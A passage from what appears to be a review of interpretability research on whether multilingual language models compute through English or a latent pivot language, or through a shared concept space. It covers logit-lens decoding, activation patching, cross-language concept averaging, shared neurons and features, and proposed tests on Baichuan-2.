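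English has a larger role in Llama-2 than in Apertus under both methods. This is the study's best evidence that an English pivot is more than an artefact of the logit lens. Aya-23's position between the two models is less secure because it depends on decoding. Under the representation probe, Aya-23 also has a clear English phase.

OLMo-2 is the hardest model to reconcile with the idea that the pivot follows the training data. Its training was more English-centred than that of Aya-23 or Apertus, yet the representation probe shows its languages as separate groups with few confident pivots. That result alone would suggest that a mostly English model doesn't have to pivot through English, but with the logit lens, OLMo-2 looks more like the other English-centred models.

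Bayazit and colleagues ran no causal tests that might have shown which probe is more accurate. They used only one kind of representation probe, and the layer-by-layer patterns differed between model families. They also left out code, mathematics, and languages with very little training text. The stability they found across subjects therefore doesn't rule out that Qwen relies on English for mathematics in particular.

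The Japanese results have had even less cross-checking. Zhong and colleagues used the logit lens to identify Japanese in LLM-jp and Swallow, and Trinley and colleagues did the same in Aya-23. Both studies scored the correct word in each language, so a general preference for some tokens is unlikely to explain their results. The overlap between Chinese and Japanese characters is a more likely source of error, and it could also affect a representation probe that groups hidden states by script. Testing either probe on translation from French into Korean would largely avoid this overlap.

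## Several pivots or one shared concept space

Probes could find Japanese words in LLM-jp's middle layers whether the model computes in Japanese there or uses representations that belong to no language but are closest to Japanese words. Even if every probe found Japanese, decoding alone could not distinguish between these two cases.

### The two arguments

The argument for several pivots runs as follows:

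1. When a model works on a task, its middle layers decode into words of some language.
2. If a layer decodes into words of a language, the model is computing in that language at that layer.
3. Different tasks bring out different languages.
4. Therefore, the model computes in several languages and has several pivots.

There is good evidence that different tasks bring out different languages. When decoded, the middle layers of LLM-jp 2.0 favoured Japanese words if the answer had to be in Chinese and English words if it had to be in French. There is much less support for inferring that a model computes in the language its layers decode into. Zhong and colleagues define "thinking" in a language as decoding into it, which makes the inference true by definition but limits the conclusion to the decoded words, leaving open how the model reaches its answer.

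The rival argument starts from the concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed for Llama-2:

1. In the middle layers, a hidden state has a part for the meaning, which is much the same in every language, and a part for the language.
2. The logit lens can express a state only in tokens, and it ranks them by how well their rows in the unembedding matrix match the state.
3. Training leaves the rows for some languages, presumably those with the most text, closer to the meaning part than the rows for others.
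4. Therefore, the decoded words lean towards those languages, although the meaning part belongs to none of them.

Dumas and colleagues write such a state as a sum, $z_C + z_\ell$, where $z_C$ stands for the concept and $z_\ell$ for the language. The two parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, so each can change without the other. The score of a token with row $u_t$ is then also a sum:

$$u_t \cdot (z_C + z_\ell) = u_t \cdot z_C + u_t \cdot z_\ell$$

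The table illustrates this with the concept of preparation in a model trained on English and Japanese. The numbers are invented, and the last column is based on the assumption that later layers double the language part.

| Output language | Word | Match with meaning | Match with output language | Score, middle layer | Score, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | English "preparation" | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
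| Chinese | Japanese 準備 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Chinese | Chinese 准备 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| French | English "preparation" | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| French | Japanese 準備 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| French | French "préparation" | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

In the middle layer, the Japanese word ranks first when the answer must be in Chinese, and the English word ranks first when it must be in French. The correct answer ranks first later in the network. This is the pattern in LLM-jp, even though the meaning part is identical in all six rows. If the sum also included a source-language part that shrank as the output-language part grew, it would produce the cascade that Zhong and colleagues describe.

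Most of the other observations fit both views. The vector that turned Swallow's English states into Japanese ones could translate out of an English pivot or change only the language part. English words can steer Llama-3's Chinese text if the model works in English, or if "good" and its Chinese equivalent share a meaning part. BLOOM's unreadable middle layers could hold a meaning part that isn't close to any language's tokens, or a pivot that changes from prompt to prompt.

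The two views imply different results when researchers move hidden states between tasks. If the part of the hidden state that represents meaning is shared across languages, a concept taken from one pair of languages should still work in another. The states should be harder to exchange if LLM-jp reaches some answers through Japanese and others through English.

### Moving the language and the concept separately

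Activation patching makes such exchanges possible. In their main example, Dumas and colleagues took Llama-2-7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31, and proceeded in five steps:

1. They ran the model on a source prompt with five German words and their Italian translations, followed by German "Buch" ("book"), the Italian label and an opening quotation mark.
2. They saved the hidden state at that quotation mark after one layer.
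3. They ran the model on a target prompt in the same format that asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon".
4. At the same layer, they replaced the state at the final quotation mark with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. They recorded the probabilities of "book" and "lemon" in both Italian and Chinese, then repeated the procedure for every layer.

Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, the most probable answer depended on the layer:

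| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | What the copied state changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | The output language |
| 16–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

The state at the quotation mark therefore carries the output language from about layer 12 and the concept only from about layer 16. Between those layers, the model takes "lemon" from the target prompt but writes it in Italian. This phase was weaker in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, which suggests that the language and the concept appear at layers closer together in those models.

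To change the concept but not the language, the researchers moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated. Information about the concept moves from that token to the quotation mark over several layers, so they replaced the token's state at the chosen layer and at every later one. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model output the Chinese word for "book". Starting later had little effect because the concept "lemon" had already reached the quotation mark.

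The researchers could thus change either the language or the concept while keeping the other fixed. Even so, the copied state could hold either a concept that any language can express or a specifically German "book" that Llama-2 can translate into Chinese. In the second case, the model would need a separate mechanism for each pair of languages.

### Averaging one concept over several languages

Dumas and colleagues tested this by mixing languages. They took the states for one concept from $k = 5$ prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. They then inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. If each state is a sum of a shared concept and a language part, the average is

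$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging across languages leaves the concept intact and blends only the language part. If the concept were different in every language, the average would be a mixture that no translation mechanism could handle well. Instead, the correct Chinese word became more probable than with a single source prompt. Averaging five prompts from one pair of languages, with different example words, brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages.

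The averaged states also worked for longer answers. When the researchers inserted them into prompts asking for a dictionary definition, the resulting definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those Llama-2 wrote when asked directly, or slightly closer.

Averaging over languages helped in every other model tested, including Aya-23-8B and Qwen1.5-7B. Only these two could be called non-English-centric, and that is arguable for both. The experiments did not include LLM-jp, Swallow, Baichuan-2 or BLOOM.

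That gap matters because the test can't detect a single pivot. Suppose Llama-2 first turned German "Buch", Dutch "boek" and Russian "книга" into an English-like "book". The resulting states would be nearly identical, so averaging them would do no harm. The result is evidence against a separate concept for each language, but it doesn't show that the shared concept is neutral. LLM-jp would be a better model to test. If it processed Chinese through Japanese and French through English, averaging the Chinese and French states should mix two pivots and make the answer worse.

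Qwen1.5 comes closest to filling the gap. *Getting More from Less* found no latent English in the model's intermediate layers, yet averaging a concept's representations across languages worked as well as it did in the Llama models. These results suggest that a model can share concepts between languages without a visible English pivot, although the lens test for latent English did not cover translation.

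#### Is English the best source of a concept?

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) came closer to distinguishing a neutral space from an English one. They patched 26 successive versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. English made up 50% of its training text for the first 90% of training and 32.5% for the rest. Spanish and French made up about 6% each, Chinese 3–4%, Russian and Polish 2–3%, and Estonian and Finnish about 1%.

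The experiment compared two sources for the inserted concept. One was the average of the model's states over many language pairs, none of which included English or either language of the target prompt (42 pairs for French-to-English translation, for example). The other was the state from a prompt that only required copying an English word. If EuroLLM's middle layers worked in English, the English states should have worked at least as well as the average, whatever the output language.

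The English states were at first the better source when the answer had to be in English, though the average was close behind. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the average did equally well or better. This is good evidence against a purely English space, even in a model where English is by far the largest language. It isn't conclusive, because copying differs from translating and an average contains less noise than a state from one prompt. English also kept an advantage as an input language, since ordinary translation from English into Chinese or Russian was at least as accurate as any patched run.

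From early in training, patching with the average worked at least as well as ordinary translation for most language pairs, so the shared space doesn't seem to develop late from separate ones. The benefit was largest for answers in English, then Chinese, then Russian, the same order as their shares of the training text. Körner and colleagues conclude that the shared space forms early, but that how well a language connects to it depends on the training data.

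They also had native speakers check the answers, and found that some of the gain from averaging was not better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model could choose "avocado", but other languages have different words for the two, so averaging over them favors "lawyer". The model also copied French "tour" unchanged into English, while patching produced the correct "tower". Dumas and colleagues' result may include such gains. That would weaken the claim that averaging makes a concept clearer, but not the claim that concepts are shared, because the average still had to carry a meaning that the output language could express.

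These experiments concern single words, and Körner and colleagues used only nouns. Schut and colleagues found an English phase most often for nouns, so the results provide little evidence about grammar or reasoning.

### When English separates from other languages

*Language Defaults Before Content* used whole sentences instead and studied when the output language becomes fixed. Its main model was the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The researchers looked for sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, for instance well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied a hidden state from the good run into the bad one at the last token of the prompt, the colon after the name of the output language. They did this one layer at a time, for 18 layers.

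To find out what the copied state contributed, they compared four sources:

- The good run for the same sentence.
- The good run for a different sentence.
- The average of all the good runs.
- The average difference between the good and the bad runs, which they added to the existing state instead of replacing it.

Only the state for the same sentence contains its particular meaning. If a state for an unrelated sentence has the same effect, the effect can't depend on that meaning.

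When the good run was a translation into English, copying had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16, all four sources switched the output to English. The metric, chrF++, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain against the English reference rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points when the copied state was for the same sentence, and from 7.8 to 28.5 when it was for another. The content began to matter one layer later. In pairs with the same output language, where only the content could improve, a matching state raised the score by 1.8 points at layer 17 and a state for another sentence lowered it by 2.4.

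The results were clearer on a reading test with four answer choices. Copying a state from a language in which the model had answered correctly raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Copying states from other questions left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing.

Most other output languages took effect later, usually at layers 22 to 24. Copied states for Chinese and Hindi switched at most 44% and 42% of translations into Khmer. Copied states switched only 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Languages with plenty of training text and a Latin script behaved more like English and took effect at layers 15 to 17. The logit lens gave similar timings. In translation from English into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 10% up to layer 23, then reached 38% at layer 24 and 97% at the last layer. The probability of Chinese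 characters also rose at layer 24.

This could explain why Dumas and colleagues found that the output language in Llama-2 was determined early. The state they copied encoded Italian as the output language, and Italian uses Latin script and has plenty of text. With Korean, the output language might have been determined much later.

The order was the same in two larger models, although English came in gradually in Llama-3.1, over layers 10 to 13.

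| Model | Layers | English takes effect | Content takes effect | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The patching results indicate that the model already distinguishes a request for English from other requests at layer 16, and distinguishes most of the others from one another only later. This differs slightly from the researchers' description of the early phase as an English default. Their fourth patching source was the average difference between runs that called for English and runs that called for another language. A default equally strong in both would have cancelled out, yet adding this difference still switched the output to English. The logit lens gives evidence that English is also present when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In translation from English into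 Nynorsk, the probability of English function words peaked at 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by the end.

An English signal that was the same for every sentence appeared before the sentence's content. If the model had first expressed the sentence in English and then translated it, English and the content would probably have appeared together. The order looks more like a preference for an output language than like translation. But the test covered only the last token, and the researchers acknowledge that other positions may carry information it can't reveal. The model could still have worked out the meaning in an English-like form at earlier words.

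The Qwen3.5 result adds to the signs of English influence in recent Qwen models. The timing of its later phase comes from the Nynorsk-Swedish and Ukrainian-Russian pairs, so it can't show whether Chinese takes effect early, as English does. The researchers also collected 336 sentences that Qwen3.5 translated well from English into Chinese but badly into Khmer. A switch to Chinese at about layer 18 in those sentences would suggest that Qwen3.5 has two favoured languages.

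### Shared neurons and shared features

Patching shows that a model can use hidden states from one language when working in another. The model may also use the same components to produce those states in different languages. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for such shared components in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, in Chinese, English, Thai, Swahili, French and German.

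The paper defines a neuron as one row or column of a parameter matrix. A neuron counts as related to a language if setting it to zero changes the model's output for text in that language by more than a threshold. Shared neurons meet this condition in all six languages. The paper calls the other language-related neurons "exclusive", although by its definition one of them could be related to up to five languages. Each group made up very roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons.

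Shared neurons became more common relative to exclusive ones from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and in other families. Within groups of similar models, the ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with scores on multilingual tests. To see whether shared neurons also mattered more, Chen and colleagues switched off each group and measured the change in perplexity ($\Delta\text{PPL}$), which rises as a model predicts text less well. For language $\ell$, the importance of a shared neuron relative to an exclusive one is

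$$\text{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta\text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}} \,/\, |N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta\text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} \,/\, |N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

where $|N|$ is the number of neurons in a group. In the first Llama and in Qwen1.5, the two groups had comparable effects. In Qwen2.5, switching off the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage. Switching off the same number of random neurons did almost none.

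Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of language-independent thought. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Some neurons are necessary for producing any sensible text, so removing one changes the output in every language. These neurons would count as shared, and removing them would do the most damage, whether or not they have anything to do with meaning. Like averaging, the test also cannot distinguish a shared concept space from an English pivot. If Qwen2.5 passed through English for all six languages, the neurons of its English pathway would all be shared.

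Later Qwen versions show more sharing between languages and also more signs of English in their middle layers. These results could mean that the languages came to share either a neutral space or one that leans towards English. Chen and colleagues did not measure which language the shared neurons favour.

Researchers can learn more about meaning from features, the patterns they extract from a model's activity, than from neurons. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the American company Anthropic. Asking for the opposite of "small" in different languages activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness. According to Anthropic, these trigger a concept of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question. The company also reports that Haiku shares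 more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a mixture of language-specific and language-independent circuits, so the model did only part of its work in a language-neutral space. Outsiders cannot relate this result to a training mix because Anthropic keeps both the model and its data private.

Studies of open models confirm the main points. Harrasse and colleagues found that small models, even one trained without English, have features common to five languages. Chen and colleagues' results support the finding that sharing grows with ability. Patching experiments add evidence that a model can use a shared concept to write in a new language. These studies have not confirmed that sharing makes the middle layers neutral.

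Features can also give a misleading picture of a model's language. *Language Defaults Before Content* found that in Gemma-3-4B, no small set of features corresponded to the signal that switched the output to English at layer 16. Copying whole states put 76% to 97% of the outputs into English, but adding or removing features associated with particular languages left the share at 0% to 5%. For closely related languages, 50 features captured more than 90% of the difference between the languages at layers 24 and 25, but even copying the whole state changed only 6% to 7% of the outputs. A model can therefore have clear features for a language that don't control its output at that position, and it can strongly favour English in a way that isn't visible from a list of its features.

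### Does a steady latent language help?

If a model really computed in its latent language, disturbing that language should make its answers worse. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* used its filler passages to test this on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 as well as LLM-jp-3. It measured steadiness with a score for each candidate language $v$:

$$\text{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_{l} \left(P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v}\right) D_l \; \mathbb{1}\left[v^*_{l+1} \neq v\right]}{\sum_{l} \left(P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v}\right) \mathbb{1}\left[v^*_{l+1} \neq v\right]}$$

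Here $P_{l,v}$ is the probability of language $v$ at layer $l$, $v^*_{l+1}$ is the leading language at the next layer, and $D_l$ measures how much the decoded predictions change between the two layers. The model's score is the lowest score over all the languages, and a low value means a steady latent language. If steadiness helps, accuracy should correlate negatively with the score.

The correlations were positive in some cases and negative in others. For English questions about geography and culture that followed English passages, the correlation was −0.97 in LLM-jp-3, −0.25 in Qwen2.5 and 0.98 in Gemma-3. In Gemma-3, accuracy fell from 29% to 12% as the passages grew longer, while the score stayed at about 0.02. So a model's accuracy can fall sharply without any visible change in the steadiness of its latent language.

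One would expect this if the decoded words were only a by-product, but the test is too weak to establish that they are. Qwen2.5 answered almost none of the Japanese or Chinese questions correctly, whichever passages it was given, so the test could not detect any effect on accuracy in those languages. Longer passages can also change both the score and the accuracy, which could create a correlation even if neither influenced the other. The score averages the size of changes between layers, so a model that switched language often but in small steps would still count as steady.

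English was Qwen2.5's steadiest latent language in 33 of the 35 combinations of question, passage language and passage length, including every combination with a Japanese question. Confusion between Chinese and Japanese tokens can't easily explain English's lead.

### A shared space that leans

A concept space that is shared across languages but biased towards some of them explains most of these findings. Concepts from different languages are interchangeable in this space, as is needed to explain the patching results, and the words nearest to them come from the languages with more training data. The language of the task also affects which words are decoded, which is why LLM-jp can yield Japanese in one task and English in another. On this view, "several pivots" accurately describes the decoded words, but the model does not process each pivot language through a separate route.

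Part of the lean toward English must lie in the model's computation, although the rival argument attributes it entirely to the unembedding matrix, and so to a biased probe. In Gemma-3, Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.1, a request for English affects the output many layers before the choice between related languages does. Schut and colleagues' finding that steering worked best with English vectors also suggests this.

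The combined view can fit almost any set of decoded words if one chooses the strengths of its parts after seeing the words, as with the invented numbers above, so it needs predictions that could fail. Baichuan-2 would be a good model to test them on, preferably in translation from French into Korean, which involves neither Chinese nor English.

| Test on Baichuan-2 | Shared space that leans towards Chinese | Chinese as a necessary step |
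|---|---|---|
| Decode the middle layers | Chinese words appear | Chinese words appear |
| Insert a concept taken from Chinese, or its average over other languages | The average works at least as well | The Chinese version works at least as well |
| Remove what distinguishes Chinese from other languages | Chinese words disappear, but most Korean answers survive | Korean answers suffer more than when another language's part is removed |

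Decoding can't distinguish several pivots from one shared concept space, so the existing evidence on Baichuan-2 doesn't settle the question. Of the three tests, removing the Chinese part would be the most informative, if researchers could do it without also damaging the meaning.

*Language Defaults Before Content* used a patching sweep to show that in Gemma-3, requests for English and other Latin-script languages took effect early, while requests for Chinese and Russian took effect late. Repeating the sweep on Baichuan-2 would test whether the training mix causes the lean. If it does, a request for Chinese should take effect early, before the content does. If English still came first and Chinese late, the cause would more likely be something about English or the Latin script that a larger share of Chinese text doesn't change.
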